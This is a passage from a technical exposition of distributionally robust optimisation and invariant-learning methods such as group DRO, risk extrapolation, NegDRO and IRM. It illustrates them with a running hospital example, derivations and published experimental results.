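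Wasserstein distance measures the cost of moving probability mass, so a Wasserstein ball can contain values that never occur in training. If c(z′, z) is the cost of moving a data point from z to z′, the worst-case risk equals

minimum over λ ≥ 0 of: λr + E_P[maximum over z′ of ℓ(z′) − λc(z′, z)].

λ can be read as a penalty per unit of movement. Suppose movement is measured by distance and the loss never changes by more than L per unit of distance. At λ = L, no move raises the loss by more than the penalty, so the inner maximum is ℓ(z) and the worst-case risk is at most E_P[ℓ] + rL. For a linear predictor with absolute error, when only the features can move, L is the norm of the coefficient vector, so the ball acts like the familiar penalty on large coefficients.

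The bound is exact if the loss still rises at its steepest rate arbitrarily far from the data, a condition that *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) states explicitly. In that case there may be no single worst distribution, only a sequence of distributions that approaches the bound by moving an ever smaller share of the data ever farther away.

Wasserstein distance of order 2 averages squared distances, so such remote moves use up too much of the allowed distance r. For smooth losses and small r, the penalty is then r times the root mean square of the loss's gradient with respect to the data point. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017) prove in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* that Wasserstein DRO is asymptotically equivalent to a gradient penalty for a broad class of losses. Samples from the worst-case distribution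 are adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead the model.

### Sampling error and real shifts

Much of the theory of balls covers the case where test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Duchi and Namkoong use a χ²-ball around a sample of size n, whose radius ρ/n shrinks as the sample grows. For bounded losses and suitable classes of predictors, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − C₁exp(−ρ), the chosen predictor's risk on the training distribution exceeds its worst-case risk over the ball by at most C₂ρ/n, where C₁ and C₂ are constants. They also construct a problem in which their method's excess risk falls at the rate (log n)/n, compared with 1/√n for ERM. In their classification experiments, the method improved accuracy on rare classes but slightly reduced it on common ones.

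This guarantee protects against an unlucky sample from the old hospital but does not cover a new one, and the protection vanishes as the sample grows. Kuhn and colleagues distinguish three cases by how fast the radius shrinks. For a Wasserstein ball, whose penalty is proportional to the radius, the critical rate is 1/√n. At this rate, the ball adds a bias of the same order as the sampling error. If the radius shrinks faster, the ball's effect is negligible compared with the sampling error, and if it shrinks more slowly, the shape of the ball dominates. The penalty of a χ²-ball is proportional to the square root of the radius, so its critical rate is 1/n, which Duchi and Namkoong use.

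To protect against a real shift, the ball must have a radius that stays fixed as n grows and is large enough to contain the test distribution Q. By the triangle inequality, a Wasserstein ball around the sample contains Q if its radius is at least the distance from Q to the training distribution plus the distance from the training distribution to the sample. More data reduce the second distance but give no information about the first. A divergence ball of any radius excludes Q if Q contains cases that were impossible in training.

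### When the worst case gives back the training optimum

A fixed radius may still have no effect on the chosen predictor. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove this for classification with f-divergence balls. If a classifier's loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, its worst-case risk depends only on its training error p. In a χ²-ball, for example, it is

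p + √(r p(1 − p)), up to a maximum of 1.

With r = 1, a training error of 10% gives a worst-case error of 40%, and a training error of 20% gives 60%. The worst-case error increases with p until it reaches 100%, so the classifier with the lowest training error also has the lowest worst-case error. If every classifier has a training error of at least 50%, they all have a worst-case error of 100%.

Practitioners train with a smooth substitute for this loss, such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues show that if the learner can choose any function and knows the training distribution, DRO with common substitutes still has a solution that makes the same classifications as the best classifier for the training distribution. For restricted models with a single real-valued output, including neural networks, every stationary point of the DRO objective is also a stationary point of ordinary ERM with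 a steeper loss. A steeper loss puts more weight on badly misclassified examples, which makes training more sensitive to outliers without directly minimising the error rate under a shift.

Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to the difference between the training loss and the error rate, and to the freedom to weight every example separately. To remove that freedom, they group the examples into categories, such as subtypes of a disease, and let only the shares of the categories change. For a χ²-ball of moderate size r, the worst-case risk is then the ordinary risk plus √r times the standard deviation of the risk across categories. Two classifiers with equal training error can now differ in worst-case error, because the errors of one may fall mostly in a single category.

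They tested this with linear classifiers on eight datasets, using the classes as the categories. On a letter-recognition dataset, the worst-case error over class shares was 36.6% for ERM, 34.7% for unrestricted DRO and 22.5% for the restricted version. The restricted version's ordinary error was higher than ERM's, at 19.3% against 14.3%. It had the lowest worst-case error on seven of the eight datasets and tied with ERM on the other. The test used the same kind and size of shift as the training objective, so the gains depend on the analyst choosing the right categories.

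Hu and colleagues accept that a steeper loss may give real robustness in regression, because training and testing use the same loss. But the running example shows that a steeper loss can fail to give robustness even in regression.

### Balls in the running example

Suppose that all the noise terms in the running example are Gaussian, and training data come from the hospital with s = 0. We want protection against laboratory offsets up to s = 8. Such an offset raises the variance of X₂ − Y from 1 to 9, and the smallest KL radius that reaches it is

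(9 − 1 − ln 9)/2 = (8 − ln 9)/2 ≈ 2.9,

which belongs to a Gaussian offset.

A ball of this radius also contains changes unrelated to the laboratory. If the slope from X₁ to Y changes from 1 to β, the KL divergence is (β − 1)²/2, which equals 2.9 at β ≈ −1.4. So the ball contains a distribution in which X₁, the cause of the illness, lowers Y instead of raising it. The causal predictor's risk under that distribution is 6.8, compared with 1 under any laboratory offset.

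DRO over this ball selects the ERM predictor. Under the training distribution, any linear predictor's error is Gaussian, with mean zero and variance equal to its training risk. The most harmful reweighting depends only on the error, and within this radius it multiplies the variance by 9. Every linear predictor's worst-case risk is therefore nine times its training risk, which gives 4.5 for ERM, 7.4 for the predictor with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, and 9 for the causal predictor. Changing the radius changes only this factor, so DRO over any KL ball selects the same predictor. The same argument applies to other f-divergences.

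A Wasserstein ball fails differently. Use the order-2 distance, and let the features move but not the target. Reaching s = 8 requires a radius of 2, because one must triple the deviation of X₂ from Y. The worst-case risk of a linear predictor is the square of

√(training risk) + r√(a² + b²).

For r above about 1.58, the minimum is at a = b = 0. The ball that contains the hospital with s = 8 therefore gives a predictor that uses neither feature and has risk 2 everywhere.

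One remedy is to change the transport cost. If only X₂ can move, the penalty becomes r|b|, and at r = 2 the solution is the causal predictor. An analyst can set such a cost from background knowledge, or learn it from several environments by assigning a low cost to moving features whose relation to the target differs between them. Even with this cost, the solution is more conservative than the one for offsets up to s = 8, because the ball allows movements of X₂ that depend on the predictor's error, whereas the laboratory offset is independent of everything else.

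| Uncertainty set | a | b | Risk at s = 0 | Risk at s = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL ball, r = 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Wasserstein ball, r = 2, both features move | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Wasserstein ball, r = 2, only X₂ moves | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Independent laboratory offsets up to s = 8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Another remedy is to restrict the ball to covariate shifts, which leave the distribution of the target given the features unchanged. Liu and colleagues call a change in that distribution a concept shift. This restriction excludes the reversed slope, but it also excludes the laboratory offset. The offset is a concept shift because the best prediction of Y from the two features is (X₁ + X₂)/2 at s = 0 and 0.9X₁ + 0.1X₂ at s = 8. ERM's predictor is the best one for every distribution in the restricted set.

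### Stable learning: choosing features under covariate shift

The same holds for covariate shift in general. Under squared loss or cross-entropy, the best prediction is E[Y | X], the mean of the target given the features, and covariate shift does not change this function. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, ERM is therefore optimal for every test distribution whose features stay in the training range. A robust method can help only if the data are limited or the model is too simple.

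Stable learning addresses this situation by selecting features. *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines a stable variable set as a subset S of the features X with E[Y | S] = E[Y | X]. If every combination of feature values has positive density in training, there is exactly one minimal stable set, and every other stable set contains it. A flexible learner that uses only S can be optimal on the test distribution if and only if S is stable.

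Stable learning algorithms look for the minimal set in two steps. They first weight the training examples so that the features become independent of one another, then run weighted least squares and keep the features with non-zero coefficients. Under these weights, the coefficient of any feature V outside the minimal set S is proportional to V's covariance with E[Y | X]. That function depends only on S, which is independent of V after weighting, so the coefficient is zero and V is dropped. The argument does not require a linear relation between the features and the target.

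For a feature in the minimal set, Xu and colleagues prove only that some suitable weights give it a non-zero coefficient. Suppose that Y = S² + noise and V = S² + separate noise, where S is now a single feature with a symmetric distribution. Ordinary linear regression relies on V because S has no linear correlation with Y. After weighting, the coefficient of V is zero, but so is the coefficient of S if the weighted distribution of S is symmetric. The algorithm therefore detects S only with weights that break the symmetry.

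Stable learning assumes that the distribution of Y given all the features is invariant, instead of testing this across environments. If Y = g(S) + noise, with noise independent of all the features, the minimal stable set consists of the direct causes of Y. But the independence assumption rules out features that Y causes. In the running example, the minimal stable set contains both X₁ and X₂, so stable learning keeps the laboratory reading.

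### Synthetic environments from one distribution

Yang and colleagues also reweight a single training distribution, but they do so to find a predictor whose risk is invariant. They assume that Y = g₀(X) + ε, where g₀ is the causal predictor and ε is independent of the prediction g₀(X). The noise may still be related to other aspects of X, so X can include features that Y causes.

Under this assumption, the mean squared error of g₀ is the same at every predicted value, so making high predictions more common and low ones rarer doesn't change its risk. If the error of another predictor g varies with the predicted value, such a reweighting changes its risk. Each reweighting acts as a synthetic environment, and it is enough to check those that keep only the examples with predictions below a threshold t, for every t.

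Let R be the squared error of g, and R̄ its mean. The penalty T(g) is the average, over thresholds t drawn from the distribution of the predictions, of

(E[R · 1{g(X) ≤ t}] − R̄ · P(g(X) ≤ t))²,

where 1{g(X) ≤ t} is 1 if the prediction is at most t and 0 otherwise. The method minimises R̄ + λT(g).

This objective has a worst-case form. Rank the predictions from 0 to 1, and give the examples at rank u the weight 1 + h(u) − (mean of h), where h is a smooth function with h(1) = 0. Yang and colleagues prove that

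R̄ + λT(g) = maximum over h of: (risk under these weights) − (1/4λ)∫h′(u)² du.

For the proof, let ψ(u) be the mean squared error at rank u minus R̄, and let Ψ(u) be the integral of ψ from 0 to u. The weights change the risk by ∫ψh, which equals −∫Ψh′ by integration by parts, because Ψ is zero at both ends. At each rank, the maximum of −Ψh′ − h′²/(4λ) is λΨ², reached when h′ = −2λΨ. Integrating this maximum over all ranks gives λT(g), because the integral of Ψ² is T(g).

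The formula penalises uneven weights instead of restricting them to a ball with a fixed radius, and a larger λ weakens the penalty. Some of the weights can be negative, and then they do not describe a real population. If λ ≤ 1/(4√T(g)), the formula gives the exact penalised worst case over genuine distributions. Otherwise, it gives an upper bound. The set of reweightings also depends on g, so the method evaluates each predictor on its own set of shifts, whereas ordinary DRO uses one set for all predictors.

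For the method to approach g₀ as λ grows, Yang and colleagues must also assume that the predictions of every predictor with T(g) = 0 are uncorrelated with ε. This assumption cannot be confirmed from one distribution alone. The assumption fails if the features and target are jointly Gaussian and the least-squares predictor differs from g₀, because the least-squares error is then independent of the features. In the Gaussian running example, T is therefore zero for the ERM predictor, and the method returns that predictor for every λ.

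### How the synthetic environments performed

Yang and colleagues first simulated a target variable and used one of its causes and one of its effects as features, with strongly non-Gaussian noise. At test time they changed how the effect responds to the target, for example by reversing its sign. ERM's mean squared error rose from 2.86 to between 8.93 and 13.86 under three such shifts. With a very large λ, the new method's error stayed at about 4.01 with or without a shift, as the causal predictor's does. The method succeeded because it found the causal predictor. The worst-case formula does not cover these shifts, because they change the distribution of the target given the features.

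With a small neural network, the fitted function did not come as close to the causal one. It was closest at λ = 100 and 500, and moved away as λ increased further. At λ = 5,000, the highest error over three shifts was 2.30, compared with 5.01 for ERM and about 1 for the causal function. Yang and colleagues suggest that the penalty computed from a sample is not exactly zero even for the causal function, so training with a large λ can select another function whose penalty happens to be lower. They have no rule for choosing λ from the training data.

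With several environments, one can compute the new penalty within each and add the weighted average to the DRIG objective. For linear predictors under DRIG's assumptions and γ ≥ 1, the sum is an upper bound on both DRIG's worst-case risk and the pooled risk plus the new penalty. It therefore bounds the effect of each kind of shift separately, but the result does not cover both shifts occurring together.

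Yang and colleagues applied the combination to the gene data from the DRIG experiments. They varied the number of perturbed training environments, kept the training sample at about 5,000 cells, and averaged the highest error over the 50 test environments across 20 random draws:

| Perturbed training environments | Pooled least squares | Anchor regression | DRIG | New penalty | DRIG with new penalty |
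|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.113 | – | – | 0.741 | – |
| 1 | 1.113 | 1.042 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| 3 | 1.033 | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.678 |
| 7 | 0.887 | 0.776 | 0.662 | 0.729 | 0.645 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

The new penalty did almost as well with unperturbed cells alone as with ten perturbed environments. DRIG needed several environments to match it, but did better with more. This fits the theory, since only DRIG relies on differences between environments.

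The figures are optimistic for all methods with a tuning parameter, because Yang and colleagues chose its value by the error on the test environments. With no perturbed environments, the best λ in every draw was the largest value they tried. Someone with data from only one environment could not have used test error to choose λ, although Yang and colleagues designed the penalty for that case.

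## Reweighting the training environments, with positive and negative weights

DRO over an f-divergence ball can change the weight of every training example separately. If the data come from several environments, one can instead reweight whole environments, so that a handful of numbers describes each possible test distribution. Let R₁(f), …, Rₘ(f) be the risks of a predictor f in m training environments. Several methods solve

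minimise over f: the maximum, over w in W, of Σₑ wₑRₑ(f),

where the weights in every w add up to 1. One can picture an adversary who sees the predictor and then picks the worst weights from the set W. The methods differ in how much choice W leaves. For ERM, W contains a single vector, the environments' shares of the training data.

### Non-negative weights

Group DRO allows any non-negative weights. Each choice corresponds to a mixture of the training environments, and the worst choice puts all the weight on the environment with the highest risk. Group DRO therefore minimises the highest risk across the training environments.

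Suppose the training data in the running example come from two hospitals, with s = 0 and s = 2. The risk is linear in s, so a mixture with weight w on the second hospital has the same risk as a hospital with s = 2w. Group DRO thus covers every s from 0 to 2. Its solution, b = 1/4, does worse than the causal predictor at s = 8, as the comparison with DRIG showed.

Arjovsky and colleagues explain why such methods only interpolate. They consider a slightly more general objective, the maximum of Rₑ(f) − rₑ, where the constants rₑ are baselines that stop noisy environments from dominating. Minimising it is the same as minimising a number M subject to Rₑ(f) − rₑ ≤ M for every e. Under standard regularity conditions, a solution comes with multipliers λₑ ≥ 0 that add up to 1 and satisfy

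Σₑ λₑ∇Rₑ(f) = 0.

The solution is therefore a stationary point of a weighted ERM objective. The baselines are constants, so they affect the weights but do not contribute to the gradient. In Arjovsky and colleagues' example, X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the noise in X₂ has variance 1 in both. Every non-negative weighting gives X₂ a coefficient between 10/11 and 20/21, although its causal coefficient is 0.

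For convex losses, the group DRO solution also minimises the weighted objective. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) shows that this can fail for non-convex losses. In its counterexample with two data points, the best worst-case loss is 0.6, but every choice of weights leads to a predictor with a worst-case loss of 1.

Mixtures can include a reversed correlation if the analyst defines the groups finely enough. Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by placing photos of waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land. They formed four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, but the uncertainty set includes a test distribution in which every waterbird is on land. This approach requires the analyst to know the spurious feature in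 advance and have labels for it in the training data.

Group DRO also has no effect on a network that fits every training example, because the risk is then close to zero in every group. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photos, the task is to predict hair colour, and gender is the spurious feature. ERM and group DRO both had 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. With a strong penalty on large network parameters, group DRO reached 86.7% and ERM 37.8%.

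Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO with fixed weights that give each group equal influence. After tuning, fixed weights did nearly as well on Waterbirds, with a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% against 91.4%. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, their worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, against 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for group DRO. These results are consistent with the non-convex counterexample, but equal influence may have been the wrong choice of weights.

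### Explained variance as the objective

In group DRO, an environment can determine the solution just because its target is hard to predict. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, subtract the risk of always predicting zero from each environment's risk. Their maximin effects minimise the maximum of this difference, Rₑ(b) − Rₑ(0), which is the same as maximising the explained variance in the worst environment.

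They assume that the features have the same distribution everywhere, with a matrix Σ of mean squares and mean products, and that the regression coefficients Bₑ differ between environments. For fixed weights, let B̄ = Σₑ wₑBₑ. The weighted explained variance is

2bᵀΣB̄ − bᵀΣb,

which is largest at b = B̄, where it equals B̄ᵀΣB̄. This expression is concave in b and linear in the weights, so the result is the same if the adversary moves first. The adversary then makes B̄ᵀΣB̄ as small as possible. The solution is therefore the point closest to the origin, as measured by Σ, among all weighted averages of the environments' coefficients.

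In one of Meinshausen and Bühlmann's examples, the first coefficient is always 1 and the second varies uniformly between −4 and 6. Pooled least squares gives (1, 1), and the maximin effect is (1, 0). If some weighted average of the coefficients is zero, the maximin effect is zero. They take this as a warning that ordinary regression could mislead. In the running example, Y has mean square 2 in both hospitals, so subtracting the baseline doesn't change the solution, which is still b = 1/4.

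### Negative weights

To protect against larger shifts than those in training, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx), which allows weights down to some negative limit −κ. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective*, use the same set of weights in a method called negative weight DRO (NegDRO). The worst choice gives weight 1 + (m − 1)κ to the environment with the highest risk and −κ to all others. Writing R_max for the highest risk, the objective becomes

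R_max + κ Σₑ (R_max − Rₑ).

With κ = 0 this is group DRO.

In the running example, the hospital with s = 2 always has the higher risk. At κ = 3 it receives weight 4 and the other hospital receives −3. The weighted risk is the risk at s = 4 · 2 − 3 · 0 = 8, so the solution is b = 0.1. DRIG with γ = 4 has the same solution, because its objective here is the same weighted sum, with fixed weights. DRIG gives the negative weight to the least shifted environment, whereas MM-REx and NegDRO let the adversary choose which environment receives it.

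An extrapolated mixture need not be a probability distribution. If all the noise and the offset are Gaussian, the combination of hospitals with weights 4 and −3 has negative density wherever the laboratory reading X₂ is close to Y. The guarantee still holds here because the squared loss of a linear predictor depends only on mean squares and mean products, which match those of a real hospital with s = 8. For other losses and models, the extrapolated risk may not correspond to any real environment.

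In Colored MNIST, a dataset that Arjovsky and colleagues made from images of handwritten digits, the test environment is an extrapolation of the training environments. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the shape of a digit predicts its label only 75% of the time. The colour agrees with the label in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% at test. In every mixture of the training environments, colour predicts the label better than shape does. But weights of 8 and −7 give an agreement of 8 · 80% − 7 · 90% = 10%, the same as at test. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports a test accuracy of 66.1% for MM-REx, 22.3% for group DRO and 17.1% for ERM.

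Large negative weights also force the risks to be equal. No term in the sum Σₑ (R_max − Rₑ) is negative, so if two risks differ by ε, the objective is at least R_max + κε. As κ grows, this lower bound grows without limit for every predictor with unequal risks. If any predictors have equal risks in all environments, the method in the limit returns the one with the lowest common risk. This can raise the risk in the easiest environment without lowering it in any other.

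### Why the objective is no longer convex

Multiplying a convex risk by a negative weight makes it concave, so a weighted sum of risks need not be convex. Under squared loss, the sum is non-convex in b if some combination of the features has a negative weighted mean square. A mean square cannot be negative under a probability distribution, so the sum is non-convex only when the extrapolated mixture is not a probability distribution.

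For an example, give the first hospital an offset with s = 2. In the second hospital there is no offset, but the illness varies more, because Y contains an extra independent term with mean square 1. With a = 1 − b, the two risks are

(1 − b)² + 3b² and 2(1 − b)² + b².

The risks are equal at b ≈ 0.41 and at b ≈ −2.41. For κ = 10, the objective has a local minimum at each of these values. The risk is 0.86 at b ≈ 0.41 and 29.1 at b ≈ −2.41. Gradient descent can end at either minimum, depending on where it starts.

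### Penalising the variance of the risks

A variant called V-REx minimises

Σₑ Rₑ + β · (variance of R₁, …, Rₘ).

V-REx also forces equal risks as β goes to infinity. With two environments, MM-REx penalises the absolute difference between the risks, and V-REx penalises its square. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* recommends V-REx in practice because its gradient changes smoothly near the point where the risks are equal. On Colored MNIST, V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy.

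The V-REx objective is not a worst-case risk over any fixed uncertainty set, because doubling the loss doubles every such risk but quadruples the variance penalty. A penalty on the standard deviation would only double, and Hu and colleagues' formula for shifts in the shares of categories has a penalty of that form.

As a result, β does not correspond to a particular size of shift. In the running example with s = 0 and s = 2, the V-REx solution satisfies 1 − 3b = βb³, so b = 0.1 requires β = 700. Measuring severity and the features in units ten times smaller would change the β required for the same predictor to 7.

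The following table compares the methods in the running example, with equally many patients from each hospital.

| Method | Weights on s = 0 and s = 2 | b | Risk at s = 0 | Risk at s = 2 | Risk at s = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Group DRO, maximin effects | any non-negative | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| MM-REx, NegDRO (κ = 1) | any down to −1 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
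| MM-REx, NegDRO (κ = 3) | any down to −3 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| DRIG (γ = 4) | −3 and 4 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| V-REx (β = 700) | no fixed set | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| MM-REx, NegDRO (κ → ∞) | no lower limit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

V-REx's results on Colored MNIST depend heavily on tuning. In DomainBed, a set of benchmarks where researchers can choose all settings using only the training environments, V-REx reached 52.1% accuracy on its version of Colored MNIST, and ERM reached 52.0%.

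### When equal risks identify the causal predictor

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proves that equal risks are enough to find the causal predictor in a linear structural causal model if the environments include three interventions on each feature, each setting that feature to a different fixed value. Suppose some features have wrong coefficients, and take one of them that does not influence the others. Setting this feature to a value x makes the risk a quadratic function of x, which can take the same value at no more than two points, so the three interventions cannot all give the same risk.

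Wang and colleagues need fewer environments. They assume a linear structural causal model with shift interventions on the features but not on the target, whose noise has the same mean square σ² in every environment. Hidden common causes may be present. Let β now be the vector of causal coefficients, and let Dₑ be the matrix of mean squares and mean products of the shifts in environment e. The risk of a predictor with coefficients b is then

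Rₑ(b) = σ² + 2h · v + vᵀ(H + Dₑ)v,

where v is an invertible linear transformation of b − β, and h and H are the same in all environments.

The identification condition requires two separate groups of environments such that some weighted average of Dₑ in one group, minus some weighted average in the other, gives a matrix Δ that is positive in every direction. If all the risks are equal, subtracting the corresponding averages of the risks gives vᵀΔv = 0. Then v must be zero, so b is the causal vector β.

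The analyst does not have to know which environments form the two groups. Two environments are enough for any number of features, provided that the shifts in one are larger in every direction. With more environments, an average of several can meet this condition even if no single one does. For example, suppose that the shifts are independent, with mean squares (3, 3, 0), (0, 0, 3) and (1, 1, 1) in three environments. The average of the first two is (1.5, 1.5, 1.5), which exceeds the third.

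The condition fails if each of three environments shifts a different feature by the same amount. The risks are then equal whenever the three entries of v have the same absolute value, and many predictors besides the causal one satisfy this. Adding an environment without shifts solves the problem. Wang and colleagues prove that their condition is also necessary when each environment shifts at most one feature.

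The running example does not satisfy the condition, because nothing shifts X₁. Every predictor aX₁, including the one that always predicts zero, has the same risk in both hospitals. NegDRO still finds the causal predictor as κ goes to infinity, because a = 1 gives the lowest risk of these predictors. Wang and colleagues prove that this works more generally if the target and the features have no hidden common causes, the shifts in every feature directly affected by the target are large enough, and these shifts are uncorrelated with those in other features.

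### Finding the solution by gradient descent

Finding an invariant predictor is NP-hard in general, and earlier methods search through all subsets of the features. NegDRO uses gradient descent instead, which could stop at a poor stationary point. Wang and colleagues show that their identification condition rules this out.

To see why, divide the NegDRO objective by 1 + κm. The worst-case weights then add up to only 1/(1 + κm), which shrinks the parts of the risk that all environments share. For fixed weights the objective is quadratic in v, so at a stationary point it equals

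(σ² + h · v)/(1 + κm).

By the identification condition, the adversary has a choice of weights for which the objective is at least

(σ² + 2h · v)/(1 + κm) + λ|v|²,

where λ > 0 measures how strongly the environments differ. The maximum cannot be below this value, so λ|v|² ≤ −h · v/(1 + κm), and therefore

|v| ≤ |h|/(λ(1 + κm)).

For finite κ, the theorem shows that every stationary point lies close to the causal coefficients, at a distance that shrinks as κ grows, although Wang and colleagues summarise the result as every stationary point being globally optimal. The argument needs a slight modification where several environments share the highest risk, because the objective may have no gradient at those points.

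With p features, n observations per environment and T steps of gradient descent, the error in the coefficients is at most of order

1/(κm) + (p/n)^(1/4) + T^(−1/4).

Halving the second term requires 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times for ordinary regression. The errors in Wang and colleagues' simulations fell at about the slower rate, and the researchers leave open whether an efficient algorithm can do better. If the shifts affect only some of the features, the guaranteed rate slows to n^(−1/8).

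### How NegDRO performed

Wang and colleagues tested NegDRO on simulated data from four environments, with 5,000 observations in each and between 5 and 120 features. Two features caused the target, and the environments shifted only the first five features. NegDRO was the only method that stayed close to the causal coefficients for every number of features. Environment invariant linear least squares, which uses exhaustive search, was more accurate with up to 20 features but exceeded the 30-minute time limit with 25 or more. DRIG did well with five features but not with more.

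In another simulation, with four features and two environments, the second environment shifted only the feature that the target affects. NegDRO approached the causal coefficients as κ grew, while DRIG moved away from them as γ grew. This is presumably due to sampling error, because the two objectives are identical in this simulation with unlimited data. In directions without a shift, the estimated difference between the risks can be negative by chance, and DRIG multiplies it by γ. NegDRO always penalises the environment with the higher risk, so it cannot lower its objective by making the difference negative. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the results to the lack of a reference environment with strictly smaller shifts in every direction, but the worst-case theorem of Shen and colleagues also allows equal shifts.

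These simulations measured the distance to the causal coefficients, which is not the same as the error in new environments. They also satisfied the assumption that the target's noise has the same mean square in every environment.

### Unequal noise in the target

If that assumption fails, requiring equal risks can exclude the causal predictor. Suppose that neither hospital has a laboratory offset, but the noise in Y has variance 1 in one hospital and 1 + t in the other. The causal predictor's risks are then 1 and 1 + t. Any linear predictor's risks differ by (1 − b)²t, which is zero only for b = 1. With b = 1, the risk is lowest at a = 0, so the method discards the cause of the illness and uses only the laboratory reading. At a new hospital with s = 8, this predictor has risk 9.

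The same problem arises if the noise in the target depends on the features, because a shift in the features then changes the causal predictor's risk. For example, if some patients' outcomes are inherently harder to predict, the risk can change with the proportion of such patients, even if the causal mechanism is the same everywhere.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports simulations in which the target's noise differs between environments. In one of them, the mean squared error of the coefficients on the non-causal features was 19.2 for risk extrapolation and 0.10 for invariant risk minimisation. Subtracting the target's variance from each risk as a baseline did not solve the problem for risk extrapolation. Invariant risk minimisation looks for a representation with the same optimal classifier in every environment. It can tolerate unequal noise because changing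 the noise variance does not change the best prediction from the causes.

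## Invariant risk minimisation: one classifier that is optimal in every environment

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) applies its invariance condition to a learned representation rather than to the observed features, so it also suits images, where no single pixel causes the label.

### The two-level problem

IRM splits a predictor into a representation Φ and a classifier w that acts on Φ(X). (The name "classifier" is customary even in regression.) Arjovsky and colleagues define the problem as

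minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ),

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has lower risk than w.

The problem has two levels because each constraint is itself a minimisation. Under squared loss or cross-entropy, the constraint means that E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in all environments where h occurs.

In the running example, Φ = X₁ satisfies the constraint, since E[Y | X₁] = X₁ for every laboratory offset. Keeping both X₁ and X₂ violates it, because their best weights change with s. A representation that discards everything also satisfies the constraint, since Y has mean zero in every hospital, and IRM excludes it only because its risk is higher.

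### From two levels to a gradient penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues soften the constraint by penalising the amount by which w violates the equations that define the least-squares solution in each environment. This penalty changes smoothly with the representation. They show that penalising the distance between w and the best classifier in each environment fails even in a simple linear case. As the representation shrinks X₂ towards zero, the best classifier needs an ever larger coefficient to compensate, so the distance penalty jumps at the point where X₂ disappears.

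One more problem remains: making Φ smaller and w larger leaves the predictions unchanged but reduces the penalty. Fixing w removes this freedom, and for linear predictors it is enough to fix w at the number 1. The representation then becomes the whole predictor f, and the practical method, IRMv1, minimises

Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + λ · (derivative of Rₑ(wf) with respect to w, at w = 1)²].

The penalty is zero if multiplying all predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 does not change the risk to first order in any environment. Under squared loss, the derivative of an environment's risk with respect to that number, evaluated at 1, is −2E[f(Y − f)].

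For f = aX₁ + bX₂ in the running example,

E[f(Y − f)] = (a + b)(1 − a − b) + b(1 − b) − b² − b²s.

If this is zero in two hospitals with different values of s, subtracting one equation from the other gives b = 0. Either equation then reduces to a(1 − a) = 0, so only the causal predictor and the zero predictor have no penalty. The causal predictor has the lower risk, and IRMv1 approaches it as λ goes to infinity.

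b shrinks slowly as λ grows. With hospitals at s = 0 and s = 2, reaching b = 0.1 requires λ ≈ 85, and reaching b = 0.05 requires λ ≈ 820. Like the parameter β in V-REx, λ does not correspond to a particular size of shift. For large λ, the objective also has local minima close to the zero predictor, where gradient descent can get stuck.

IRMv1 also keeps the cause of the illness in the earlier example with no offsets, where the noise in Y has variance 1 in one hospital and 1 + t in the other. E[f(Y − f)] differs between the hospitals by b(1 − b)t, so b must be 0 or 1. With b = 1, the remaining equation is a² + a + 1 = 0, which has no real solution, so b must be 0.

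### The linear theorem

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a condition that holds in the training environments can extend to all environments. They assume that Y = γ · Z₁ + ε, where Z₁ is a vector of hidden variables and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z₁. The learner observes d features X, a linear mixture of Z₁ and other hidden variables Z₂. They also assume that a linear map can recover Z₁ from X. Z₂ may be correlated with ε, so using it can improve predictions in training but make them much worse in other environments.

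Let Φ be a linear representation of rank r, meaning it keeps r independent combinations of the features. The theorem requires more than d − r + d/r training environments, which must differ enough from one another. If one classifier on top of Φ is optimal in all of them, it is also optimal in every environment that fits the model.

For the proof, let β be the coefficients for which β · X = γ · Z₁, and let v be the coefficients of the learned predictor. The classifier is optimal in environment e exactly when Φ maps the vector

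E[XXᵀ](v − β) − E[Xε]

to zero, with both means taken in e. The vectors that Φ maps to zero form a space of dimension d − r. The diversity condition, called linear general position, says that for every v ≠ β the vectors from the different environments span more than d − r dimensions. Φ cannot map all of them to zero, so v must equal β.

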